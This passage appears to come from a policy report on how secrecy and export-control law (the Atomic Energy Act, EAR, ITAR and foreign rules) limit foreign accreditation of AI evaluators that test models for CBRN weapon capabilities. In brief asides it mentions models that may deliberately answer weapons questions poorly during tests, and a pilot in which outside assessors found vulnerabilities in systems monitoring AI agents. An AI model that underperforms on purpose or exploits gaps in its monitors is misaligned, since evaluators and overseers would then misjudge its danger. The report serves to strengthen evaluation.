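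General security agreements cannot open up American nuclear weapon data either. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* forbids any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except through one section of the Atomic Energy Act, section 144. That section, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, authorises cooperation for several purposes, and each kind requires a formal agreement with the country concerned:

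- For civil nuclear energy, the United States may share data on subjects such as reactors and safety, but nothing on the design or fabrication of weapons.
- For military planning, it may share what a nation or a regional defence organisation needs for defence plans, training, compatible delivery systems, and judging what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons. The recipient must be contributing substantially to mutual defence.
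- For weapon development, it may exchange data that a nation needs to improve its own nuclear weapons, if that nation has already made "substantial progress" in developing them.
- Since 1994, it has also been able to share data needed to account for weapons and nuclear material, to verify a treaty, or to set international standards for classifying such data.

None of these purposes covers checking a testing organisation's competence. Treaty verification comes closest, because inspectors and assessors do similar work. If states agreed by treaty to test AI models for nuclear weapon capabilities, the President might be able to authorise some sharing to verify compliance. A recognition arrangement between accreditation bodies would not qualify, because it is not a treaty.

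### The 1958 agreement with Britain

Congress added the provision on weapon development on 2 July 1958. The next day the two governments signed the agreement now known as the Mutual Defence Agreement. Its preamble records that both countries had made "substantial progress" with atomic weapons. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has.

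The original *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) let the recipient use what it received only for defence plans in the two governments' mutual interests, unless they agreed otherwise for civil uses. The state that owns the information can also specify which categories of people may see it. Later amendments reworded parts of the agreement, but it still rests on military purposes, and the main ones closely match those in the Atomic Energy Act. Before sharing information about the weapons themselves, the owning state must decide that the other state needs it to improve its ability to design, develop or make them.

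The most recent amendment slightly strengthens the case for AI testing. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) clarifies that the military purposes cover support for "nuclear threat reduction capabilities". For the Department of Energy, this work includes preventing nuclear material from reaching non-state groups and countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. A joint British and American test of whether a model could help terrorists build a bomb seems to fit that description reasonably well.

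The amended text still bars Britain from giving American information to a third country or an international organisation unless the United States has met its own legal requirements for sharing it there and authorises Britain to do so, or has told Britain that it has already shared the same information with that recipient. The same rule applies to British information held by the United States. The state that owns the information also still applies its own internal processes before releasing it.

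### Three assessors ask to watch

Suppose an American evaluator is about to test whether a new model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The test will take place at a Department of Energy laboratory, and officials have written the questions using Restricted Data. Three accreditation assessors, one British, one Japanese and one Brazilian, ask to witness it. The British and Japanese assessors have clearances from their own governments, and the Brazilian assessor has none.

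The British assessor would get furthest, but the request would probably stop at the Department of Energy. The British government would have to confirm the assessor's clearance and support the visit, and the department would have to agree that the agreement covers the information and that the assessor needs it. The provision on weapon design is little help, because watching a test for accreditation does not improve Britain's nuclear weapons. The assessor could argue that the visit supports nuclear threat reduction. An American official who wanted the visit to happen might accept this, but one who did not could reasonably answer that accreditation is a civilian service.

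The Japanese request fails earlier, under the Act, before anyone considers whether the assessor needs to know. The United States might accept the clearance for other secrets, but the security agreement with Japan cannot authorise the release of Restricted Data. Japan has no nuclear weapons, so it cannot have made substantial progress in developing them. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States covers only civil uses, and the Act excludes weapon design from civil cooperation. In principle, the President could authorise sharing with Japan for military planning, since Japan contributes to mutual defence, but that would require a new agreement and a military reason.

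The Brazilian assessor has the same problem and also lacks a clearance. An American company can apply for a permit to use some Restricted Data, but regulations in the eCFR exclude foreign companies and anyone who is not a US citizen. A Brazilian clearance would not help much, even if the United States accepted it, because the assessor would then be in the same position as the Japanese colleague.

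Had the test contained other kinds of sensitive material, the answers would have been different.

| What the assessor would see | British, cleared | Japanese, cleared | Brazilian, uncleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design data | A legal route exists, but the request probably stops at purpose and need to know | Stops at the Atomic Energy Act | Stops at the Atomic Energy Act and at clearance |
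| Other classified information, such as intelligence on a biological weapons programme | Possible if the owning agency consents and accepts the need to know | Possible on the same terms, if the security agreement covers the information | Stops at clearance, except in rare cases |
| Hazardous but unclassified material | Possible if the evaluator agrees, though some items may need an export licence | Same | Same |

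The rare cases in the second row involve a "limited access authorization", which American agencies can give to a foreign national with unusual expertise. It covers only information the United States could release to that person's country, and it excludes Restricted Data.

### Does an accreditation visit count as defence work?

A nuclear evaluation is meant to find dangerous models, and a badly run one could miss them, so checking that the evaluator is competent could be part of the security work. Britain and the United States could state this expressly, since they have already clarified the purposes of their agreement once.

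But the British accreditation body would want to publish the accreditation and open its files to foreign peer evaluators. Under the 2024 text, both governments would have to review anything meant for publication that drew on the shared information. They might well approve a short statement that the evaluator is competent, but they could not let peer evaluators from other countries read the assessor's notes on the questions without meeting the conditions for sharing with third states. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes the agreement as the basis for cooperation on maintaining Britain's nuclear deterrent, a very different purpose from keeping a public register of laboratories.

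American law restricts even civilian inspectors working under treaties. The Secretary of Energy may not allow the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, to inspect a national security laboratory until the Secretary has certified to Congress that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data. Congress reenacted this rule in December 2025 (U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities*). An accreditation body has much less legal standing than the agency, so it should not expect easier access.

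On balance, the existing agreements do not fit a visit to a test containing nuclear weapon data, except possibly for a British assessor whose government treats the visit as joint security work. They fit classified chemical and biological tests better because the Atomic Energy Act does not apply to those tests. An agency can therefore choose to release the information under a general security agreement, although the third-state limits still apply.

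Governments could write a new agreement for AI testing, but if it covered Restricted Data, it would have to serve a purpose in the Act unless Congress added one. Even amending an existing agreement can be slow. When Britain and the United States amended theirs in 1959, the Prime Minister told Parliament that the new text had to lie before Congress for sixty days before taking effect (Hansard (1959)). By the time the governments had negotiated the text and Congress had considered it, the evaluator would probably be testing a different model.

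## Export controls on unclassified test material

Export controls can prevent a foreign assessor from seeing a test even when none of it is classified. A government that restricts exports of a nerve agent precursor usually also restricts unpublished instructions for making it. An evaluator may therefore need a licence to show parts of a test to a foreigner, even in the evaluator's own office.

### When watching a test is an export

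The main American rules for technology with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as in force in August 2026, treats the release of covered technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A release can happen when the person inspects something that reveals the technology, or through a spoken or written exchange. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the American national laboratory SLAC, gives reading specifications and hands-on training as examples.

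An assessor could therefore receive an export by reading an answer key, seeing a model's answer on a screen, or hearing a grader explain why a step would fail. Taking no notes and promising to keep everything confidential makes no difference.

Test material is subject to the EAR only if it contains "technology", which roughly means information required to develop, produce or use a particular item. Much of what an assessor examines under ISO/IEC 17025 should fall outside that definition, including training records, statistical methods, the rule for deciding a result and a screen that shows only scores. The controls mainly affect detailed questions, answers, graders' explanations and model outputs.

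Boston College's *Key Definitions* counts citizens, lawful permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum as US persons rather than foreigners. A Japanese assessor with a green card could therefore watch the test without a licence. An American who works for a British accreditation body could watch it too, but sending the notes to the office in Britain would be an ordinary export.

### Which agency's rules apply

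The EAR leave out anything that another agency controls exclusively, so an evaluator has to check the other agencies' rules before relying on them.

| Rules | Department | Unclassified information covered | Example from a CBRN test |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | State | Technical data for items on the US Munitions List | Details of a chemical weapon |
| 10 CFR Part 810 | Energy | Technology for producing special nuclear material | Details of uranium enrichment |
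| EAR | Commerce | Technology for dual-use items, and most other technology | Production of a listed pathogen or precursor chemical |

The ITAR definition in eCFR's *Technical data* covers information required to design, make, operate, repair or test a defence article. It excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, so it does not cover a question about basic chemistry, even if a weapons designer would need to know the answer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions*, whether the recipient intends a military or civilian use does not by itself decide whether the ITAR apply, so an evaluator cannot avoid them by explaining that the assessor is doing safety work.

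The ITAR do not apply to nuclear information that the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls under the Atomic Energy Act. Data on nuclear weapons may turn out to be Restricted Data, which no export licence can release.

If the evaluator cannot tell whether the ITAR apply, it can ask the State Department for a ruling. The department gives a preliminary response within 10 working days of a complete request, and an applicant who has no final answer after 45 days can ask for faster treatment. This could work for a fixed set of questions that the evaluator plans to use for a year, but it is much less useful for answers that a model will write in the next few days.

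### Why secrecy removes an exemption

All three sets of rules generally exempt information that is already public, though they define "public" differently. Under the EAR, information is published once it is available to the public with no restriction on further distribution, so posting it on an open website is enough. The ITAR list particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States, and otherwise require government approval for public release. The Part 810 rules quoted in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* exclude publicly available information and technology and the results of fundamental research.

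The EAR also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university group that plans to publish its whole test might qualify. An evaluator that keeps its answer key private because the answers are dangerous will not, since BIS treats research results as subject to the EAR once a researcher or company decides to restrict them. The ITAR exclusion is narrower and covers only accredited American universities and colleges.

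The EAR also excludes some technology released for a "standards-related activity". The definition includes applying a standard and expressly names conformity assessment procedures, so an assessment against ISO/IEC 17025, which anyone can buy, would probably count. But apart from some narrow provisions for encryption and spacecraft, the exclusion covers only technology that is not on the Commerce Control List or is on it for anti-terrorism reasons alone. It therefore does not cover the material most likely to need a licence, which is technology for making listed pathogens and chemical precursors, because that is listed for its link to chemical and biological weapons.

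### The assessor's nationality and the licence

If no exclusion applies, the evaluator has to find out the assessor's citizenship and permanent residency. Under the EAR, only the most recent of these counts. The ITAR, as Boston College explains, treat a release as an export to every country in which the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A British assessor who was born in China and gave up Chinese citizenship decades ago would be treated as British under the EAR, but as both British and Chinese under the ITAR.

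Whether a release subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. Commerce requires a licence to share unpublished technology for producing listed pathogens with any country, including Canada. For listed chemical precursors, it generally exempts members of the Australia Group. The group is an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates controls on chemical and biological items. An assessor from a close ally might therefore need a licence for a biology test but not for a chemistry test.

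Under Part 810, the US Energy Department generally authorises many kinds of nuclear cooperation with listed countries. Cooperation on enrichment or reprocessing needs specific permission even with those countries, and an AI evaluation of nuclear risks is likely to cover both because they can produce material for weapons.

The ITAR normally require a licence to share controlled material with any foreigner. An exemption for AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, took effect in September 2024. It lets approved organisations in the three countries share many defence articles and much technical data without individual licences. A British accreditation body would first have to become an authorised user. The exemption also excludes some technologies, including some related to chemical and biological agents, so it may not cover the parts of a CBRN test that an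 assessor most wants to see. Peer evaluators may also come from other countries, which the exemption does not cover.

Evaluators without an exemption can apply for a licence, but the State Department has wide discretion, and courts cannot review its decisions under ordinary administrative law. However, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the department's export control office authorise exports on its own initiative, including for pilot programmes. The US government could use this power to try out foreign assessment without new legislation. The EAR and the ITAR also exempt some transfers made by or for the US government, which might give CAISI more freedom than a private evaluator.

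A licence for the assessor does not determine what the accreditation body may do with the file afterwards. If the British body lets a Brazilian peer evaluator read technology that came from the United States under the EAR, BIS treats this as a deemed re-export to Brazil unless an exception applies. One exception covers people from countries that could have received the technology without a licence. The others cover only permanent and regular employees, and contractors qualify only if they work full time and exclusively for the organisation. Neither a visiting peer evaluator nor a professor who assesses laboratories a few weeks a year would qualify as an employee under these rules.

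However, the accreditation body can keep an encrypted copy. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export under the EAR if the encryption is strong and end-to-end, nobody else has the key, and nobody deliberately stores the data in a country on BIS's arms embargo list. The file could stay encrypted in Britain until the United States approved someone to read it.

### Three items from one test

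The British, Japanese and Brazilian assessors who could not watch the nuclear weapon test would have less trouble with unclassified biology and chemistry tests. Suppose an American evaluator wants to show them a set of biology questions, a chemical protocol and a live session with a model.

The evaluator took every biology question and answer from papers in open journals. All three assessors can probably read the set without a licence, even though the evaluator keeps it private, because its contents are already public. The evaluator would be wise to record a source for every answer. But if an expert has combined several papers into a working procedure that no single paper contains, the combination may be new. A grader who explains what the papers left out also gives the assessor unpublished information. If that information concerned the production of a listed pathogen, the evaluator would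 need a licence for all three assessors.

The 2024 WMDP benchmark is an early example of how developers handled export controls. Li, Pan and colleagues wrote several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Before release, they filtered out sensitive material and checked that the questions complied with the EAR and the ITAR. Anyone, including a foreign assessor, can now read them. But such screening tends to remove the questions most closely related to actual weapons. A foreign regulator would learn rather little about an evaluator's work on those questions from an accreditation that covered only the ones that remained.

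The chemical protocol describes an improved way of making a precursor. The evaluator's own chemist wrote it, and it has never been published. The evaluator has decided to keep it secret, so it is not fundamental research. If the precursor has legitimate industrial uses and is on the Commerce list, the British and Japanese assessors could probably read the protocol without a licence because their countries belong to the Australia Group. The Brazilian assessor would need one because Brazil is not a member. If the protocol instead described how to make a warfare agent on the Munitions List, the ITAR would apply and all three assessors would need a licence or an exemption.

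Nobody can do this export control analysis before the live session, because the model's answers do not exist yet. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such outputs, because the definitions depend on the information itself, not on who or what produced it. New combinations of public facts may not count as published. Making the model open to the public does not make its answers published either, since it writes each one for a single user.

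The article reports a small test of the problem by the Law Reform Institute. With help from an ITAR specialist, the institute put straightforward questions to public models from four American developers, without using tricks to get past their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of defence article. The institute built nothing from the answers, so it did not confirm that they were right, and it has not disclosed the categories. Still, an evaluator that tests a model with its safeguards removed should expect answers containing controlled information at least as often.

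Classifying one answer for export control can take an expert hours. The evaluator could record the session, have a specialist review it and show the assessors only the parts that need no licence. This is much safer, but the assessors would no longer see the test as it happened. A licence covering everything the model might output on a subject would be better for them, if an agency were willing to grant one.

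### Who exports a model's answer?

There appears to be no official guidance on how export controls apply to AI outputs. Just Security found in late 2025 that neither the State Department nor BIS had issued any authoritative guidance, and BIS's definitions of "export" and "release" still did not mention AI outputs in August 2026.

The article concludes that when a company keeps a model on its own servers, the company is the exporter because it controls access and safeguards. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. An accreditation visit is a little simpler because the evaluator decides who sits at the screen, so it would probably be responsible for the release. A cautious developer might still want a say in who attends.

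On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and controlled access to particular models, regardless of their output. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

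The concern was hacking, not CBRN weapons, but a foreign assessor testing either model would have lost access that afternoon. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to search for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

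The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

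Even if the order exceeded the department's powers, an accreditation body could not safely ignore a similar one. A body that sends foreign assessors to American evaluators needs to plan for losing access to a model partway through an assessment. The order also left unclear who is responsible for ordinary outputs, because it controlled the models themselves and gave no rule for deciding whether a particular answer needs a licence.

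### Other countries' rules

Members of the Australia Group control broadly the same chemicals, pathogens, equipment and related technology, and they exempt public information and basic scientific research. But the group is not a treaty, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. An assessor therefore has no right to see a protocol held in another member country, even if the assessor's own country controls the same protocol.

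The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Emailing a controlled answer key from Paris to Tokyo is an export, as is making it available online to someone outside the EU, but showing it to a visitor in Paris generally is not. The regulation restricts technical assistance to temporary visitors from outside the EU, but mainly if the provider knows, or the authorities have warned the provider, that the items involved may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. It exempts residents of some close partner countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States, from this restriction.

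Britain has a similar approach. It controls electronic transfers abroad, and it restricts transfers within the country if the person sharing the technology knows, or the government has warned them, that it may be for weapons of mass destruction. An accreditation visit would not normally raise this concern, because the assessor wants the technology only to judge a test.

A foreign assessor would therefore do better to visit an evaluator in London or Paris than to watch by video link, which could make the same session an export. Visiting an American evaluator does not have this advantage. Visiting Europe would also not remove American controls on a test there that used unpublished American technology, because the EAR can apply to that technology abroad.

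China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the American model because it covers supplying controlled items, including technical data, to foreign organisations and individuals. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it restricts or prohibits. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including those that recommend content to individual users.

If China restricted the export of a model, a foreign evaluator might need a licence to run it on computers abroad. Testing it through a public website might not need one, since the model would stay in China. Any exemption for technology that is already public would probably not cover an unreleased version without safeguards.

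## Which steps of an accreditation assessment secrecy blocks

An accreditation assessment has about ten steps, from the application to the repeat visits after accreditation. An assessor without access to classified or export-controlled material can still do useful work at nearly all of them, but probably can't learn enough to justify accrediting the evaluator for a test that relies on that material.

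The assessor checks the evaluator's general competence, which any good test of an AI model requires. This includes sound statistics, proper records, impartial staff and skill in drawing out a model's full ability, since a model may do badly only because the evaluator prompted it badly. The assessor also checks subject competence, which in a CBRN test means that the questions deal with the obstacles that really stop people making weapons, and that graders can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

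Accreditation bodies already divide the work in roughly this way. In Britain, UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) has a lead assessor examine the management system while technical assessors judge technical competence. In Australia, lead assessors are full-time employees and technical assessors are unpaid specialists, many from universities and laboratories, according to NATA's *Technical Assessor Information and Guidance Document* (2025).

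Written requirements can also be split into general ones and ones specific to a type of test. The American accreditation body A2LA uses ISO/IEC 17025 and a separate document of specific requirements to accredit laboratories that identify chemical warfare agents and dangerous pathogens. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2021) similarly supplements ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories that evaluate IT security. But accreditation is always for particular tests, so an evaluator cannot be accredited for general competence alone. It should not be accredited for a nuclear test if its nuclear questions are useless, even if its records are immaculate.

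### Before the visit

The evaluator first signs an agreement with the accreditation body. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17011, 2017) sets the minimum terms. The evaluator must give access to the staff, premises, equipment and records that the accreditation body needs to verify the evaluator's competence, and must arrange for the body to watch it work on request. If the evaluator conceals information, the accreditation body must reject the application or stop the assessment.

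An evaluator that the law forbids to show an answer key may be unable to keep its promise of access, even if it explains this openly and so isn't concealing anything in the ordinary sense. Both the standard and UKAS allow an accreditation body to leave details out of its public register for security reasons, but neither has a similar exception for withholding information from assessors.

The application also states the scope, which for a testing laboratory means what it tests, which characteristic it measures and what type of test it uses. An entry such as "language models; ability to assist nuclear weapon design; written answers graded by experts" reveals very little, so even an evaluator with secret tests could usually provide one.

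A flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within limits the accreditation body has confirmed, is harder to assess. Evaluators would probably want one, because they have to rewrite their questions as models improve. The assessor would then have to judge both the quality of the current questions and the evaluator's ability to write good new ones, which takes more subject knowledge.

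Before going further, the accreditation body must check that it can assemble a suitable team. The team as a whole has to understand the scope well enough to make a reliable assessment. If nobody who knows the weapons science is allowed to see the test, the process should arguably stop at this step.

The next step is document review. The evaluator can usually send its quality manual, statistical plan and training rules to anyone. The report that validates the test is harder to share, because it explains why the questions measure what they should. A sanitised version might record that six specialists agreed the questions cover the main obstacles to building a weapon, without naming the obstacles. The assessor could check the specialists' qualifications and how they settled disagreements, but not whether they had overlooked something important.

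### At the evaluator's premises

Assessors check staff competence partly by reading records. NIST's *Part 285 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations* sets the rules for the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). Its assessors read the CVs, job descriptions, training records and competency evaluations of everyone who routinely does or affects the testing, but they need not see salaries or medical information. Accreditation therefore already lets laboratories withhold some information, if it has no bearing on the conclusion.

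An evaluator could show an assessor an anonymised CV for a grader who had spent a career in a weapons laboratory. But the assessor would normally also want the grader to explain a few marks, and the grader might have to refuse. The assessor would then know that the grader ought to be competent, but would have seen no evidence that they grade well.

Keeping graders anonymous also makes impartiality harder to check. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025 Assessment Worksheet* (2021) lists the standard's impartiality clauses next to a column for evidence from discussions, observation and documents. An assessor can collect most of that evidence without knowing anything about weapons. But if the graders' names are secret, the assessor has to rely on the evaluator to disclose whether any of them used to work for the developer of the model being tested.

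An evaluator may be able to show a certificate for its facilities. MOD (2024), guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence for its suppliers, explains that a facility security clearance assures the contracting authority that a particular site will protect classified assets. The clearance is good evidence of security, but it does not show that the site is suitable for testing an AI model. A classified network may have less computing power or fewer software tools than the developer's own systems, which could make the model look less capable than it is. To rule this out, the assessor has to see how the evaluator set up the model.

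Secrecy most obviously obstructs witnessing. An evaluator could offer a rehearsal instead of a live test, with the usual staff following the usual procedure but using harmless questions. UKAS prefers to watch live work but accepts demonstrations, and ISO/IEC 17011 lets an accreditation body omit witnessing if it justifies the omission. UKAS will also consider other techniques if regulatory or contractual restrictions rule out a demonstration. However, it has in mind a temporary restriction, where some work is only allowed after accreditation and UKAS may then witness it at the first opportunity. A secrecy law may prevent UKAS from ever witnessing the work.

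A rehearsal would show whether staff follow the procedure and record which version of the model they used. It would be weaker evidence that they can draw out the model's full ability, because a model that answers questions about paint may refuse questions about weapons or deliberately answer them poorly. Staff have to notice this from the model's output.

Direct access can also reveal problems that nobody has written down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was a single pilot and did not concern CBRN tests, but it suggests that an assessor who saw only documents and rehearsals would miss some problems.

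### Past files and proficiency results

Assessors also look at finished work. UKAS's methods include "vertical" assessment, which usually means following one job from the customer's request to the final report. Suppose two graders gave a model's answer a 3 and a 1, and the final score was 2. A sanitised copy of the file would include the date, model version, settings and scores, but leave out the question and answer. The assessor could check that the evaluator had followed its own rule for combining scores, but could not tell what score the answer deserved.

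Real disagreements can be larger than this, as they were among the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1. A statistician could spot the disagreement from anonymous scores, but only a chemist who can read the conversations could decide who was right.

ISO/IEC 17011 requires the assessor to examine a representative sample of the evaluator's work. But removing secrets from a file takes time, so an evaluator would probably prepare a few files in advance and could choose its best ones. The assessor also could not independently confirm that a sanitised file matches the original.

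Secrecy affects proficiency testing less. In these tests, an organiser gives several laboratories the same item to test and compares their results. Under the NVLAP rules, failing to take part in a scheduled round or to meet the required standard counts as a nonconformity, and NVLAP will deny or suspend accreditation if the laboratory does not resolve it. For AI evaluators, an organiser could circulate a set of answers from an AI model and compare the grades the evaluators give them. The assessor would mainly need to see how well the evaluator did, not the answers themselves.

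Nobody appears to compare how different evaluators grade the same answers on CBRN tests yet. Agreement between evaluators would not prove that their grading was correct, because their graders could share the same mistaken belief. An assessor who could not see the answers would also have to trust the comparison's organiser to have included some that were difficult to grade.

### Findings, decision and surveillance

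At the end of a visit, the team reports its findings and describes any nonconformities in writing. Its comments on competence must adequately support its conclusions. A cleared assessor who finds a mistake in a nuclear answer key may produce a classified finding, because explaining the mistake could reveal the correct answer. An assessor without access to the key could write little about it. If the team cannot reach a conclusion on a finding, it refers the finding back to the accreditation body, whose staff may have no more access than the team.

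Charnock and colleagues recommend that, in outside reviews of AI developers, a developer that refuses access should give its reasons and the reviewers should state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. Both practices could also help in accreditation assessments. Reviews with incomplete access can still be valuable. For example, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in 2026 although they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Investigators can report what they found and list what they could not check, but an accreditation body has to decide whether each test belongs in the scope.

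Someone who did not take part in the assessment makes the accreditation decision, and must first be satisfied that the information is adequate. If the report contains nothing on subject competence, the decision-maker should refuse accreditation or remove the test from the scope. If a cleared assessor writes a full report but the decision-maker is not allowed to read it, the accreditation body has to rely on the assessor's judgment alone, which defeats the purpose of having a different person decide.

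UKAS typically makes its first surveillance visit six months after accrediting a laboratory, then returns every year, and covers all of the laboratory's technical activities within four years. NVLAP can also visit unannounced. A foreign assessor who needs a licence or a government's permission cannot do that. Surveillance is especially important for AI evaluators because their test questions change. An assessor who could not read the new questions would not know whether they were as good as those in use when the evaluator was accredited.

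### Does secrecy mainly block subject competence?

An assessor with no access to weapons information can check an evaluator's statistics, procedures, training and rules for deciding a result, but mostly can't check whether the questions and grades are right.

But secrecy also weakens some checks of general competence. The assessor has to trust the evaluator on whether graders have conflicts of interest and whether the sanitised files are typical and accurate. The most serious gap is probably in judging how well the evaluator draws out a model's abilities, because doing this poorly tends to make a dangerous model look safe. Rehearsals with harmless questions help only if the model behaves much the same way when the questions are about weapons.

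### Three tests and three assessors

In a hypothetical case, an American evaluator seeks accreditation for three tests. The biology test is multiple choice and draws only on published papers. The chemistry test uses unpublished technology for making a precursor on the Commerce Department's control list, and experts grade written answers. The nuclear test contains Restricted Data.

The assessors are a Brazilian with no clearance, a Japanese assessor with a clearance the United States accepts, and an American authorised to see Restricted Data. Nobody has an export licence. The assumptions in this case are that a proficiency scheme exists for each test, its results are unclassified, and the decision-maker can see whatever the assessor can.

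"Yes" means the assessor can reach the full conclusion the step is meant to provide. "Part" means the assessor can reach only some of it, mostly the part about general competence.

**Illustrative table: steps each assessor can complete**

| Step | Biology: any of the three | Chemistry: Brazilian | Chemistry: Japanese | Nuclear: Brazilian | Nuclear: Japanese | Chemistry or nuclear: American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
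| Application and scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document review | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| Staff competence | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| Facilities and security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Witnessing | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes |
| Past test files | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| Proficiency results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
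| Findings | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| Decision | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Surveillance | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| **Steps completed** | **10** | **3** | **9** | **2** | **3** | **10** |

The Japanese assessor's clearance helps only with the nuclear facilities, where the host might let a cleared visitor into the building while no Restricted Data is on display. In chemistry, the assessor's advantage comes from Japan's membership of the Australia Group. Even so, the assessor cannot watch a live chemistry session in full, because nobody can check in advance whether the model's answers will contain something under stricter control. The accreditation body could reasonably justify using a reviewed recording and past files instead.

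With an export licence, the Brazilian assessor would get at least as far in the chemical test as the Japanese assessor. A British assessor with a security clearance might get further than either in the nuclear test, if both governments accepted the visit as joint security work.

The steps are not equally important, so the totals should not be read as marks out of ten. The "No" at the decision step means the accreditation body cannot accredit the evaluator for that test, however many other steps the assessor completes. A body that strictly applied the rule about assembling a suitable team would not begin those assessments.

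### Peer evaluators face the same restrictions

The American assessor completes every step, so an American accreditation body could accredit the evaluator for all three tests. Other countries benefit only if they have reason to trust that assessor's work. ISO/IEC 17011 allows one accreditation body to use another's assessment if it has assurance that the other followed the standard. This assurance normally comes from peer evaluation, which here would involve a team from foreign accreditation bodies. For the nuclear test, that team would need to see much the same material as the assessor, and the law would bar most of its members from seeing it for the same reasons.

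The team could still check that the accreditation body had a sensible procedure for choosing assessors and that someone other than the assessor made the decision, but it could not find out whether the assessor had noticed that the nuclear questions were too easy.

A peer evaluator also could not leave the room whenever the discussion turned to weapons, because IAF/ILAC rules require each assessment that the team witnesses to cover all the requirements of the accreditation standard and part of the laboratory's technical scope. A visit limited to record keeping and statistics would probably not count.

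The accreditation body would probably keep the nuclear assessment away from the team. It could leave it off the list it gives them and offer the assessment of a laboratory that tests concrete instead. Recognition covers all testing under ISO/IEC 17025, so the body could pass, and its nuclear accreditation would then have the same formal standing as its accreditations for concrete testing. Under the IAF/ILAC rules, planners are to consider difficulties with access to records, but the examples given are paper files and foreign languages, and the rules contain no procedure for classified files.

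The assessor of a nuclear evaluator knows that no foreign expert will read the file, at this peer evaluation or any later one. Peer evaluators never see most ordinary laboratories either, but the assessor of a concrete laboratory knows that they might read that file. If an accreditation body has 300 testing laboratories and the team reads 15 files at random, each laboratory has a one in 20 chance of selection. Good work elsewhere is also poor evidence about the nuclear assessment, because an accreditation body can be excellent at judging concrete laboratories and still choose a nuclear assessor who does not recognise a bad question about weapon design.

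A regional group could expose this gap by making CBRN testing of AI models a separate category within ISO/IEC 17025. Peer evaluators must review a representative sample of files from such categories, so they would have to ask for the nuclear files or explain why they were missing. They might also lack the knowledge to judge the files they received. Their teams can include outside technical experts only for areas recently added to the arrangement, and testing is not one of them.

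The accreditation body's internal checks don't fill the gap very well. Somebody must observe each assessor at work, normally at least every three years, and for the nuclear test that observer would need access too. The assessor, the observer and the decision-maker would then all depend on the same government for access, and that government might also have written the test. Even if all three are honest and careful, foreign peer evaluators are supposed to provide a check by people who don't depend on that government. Without one, a foreign regulator would have good reason to treat the nuclear accreditation as an assurance from the US government, whatever its formal standing under the recognition arrangement.

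## How Common Criteria recognition handles classified uses

Security agencies already accept some of one another's test results. The Common Criteria are public rules for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls, encrypted drives and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), whose current text dates from 2014, governments recognise certificates from other member countries, so a manufacturer can sell a product in many countries with one evaluation.

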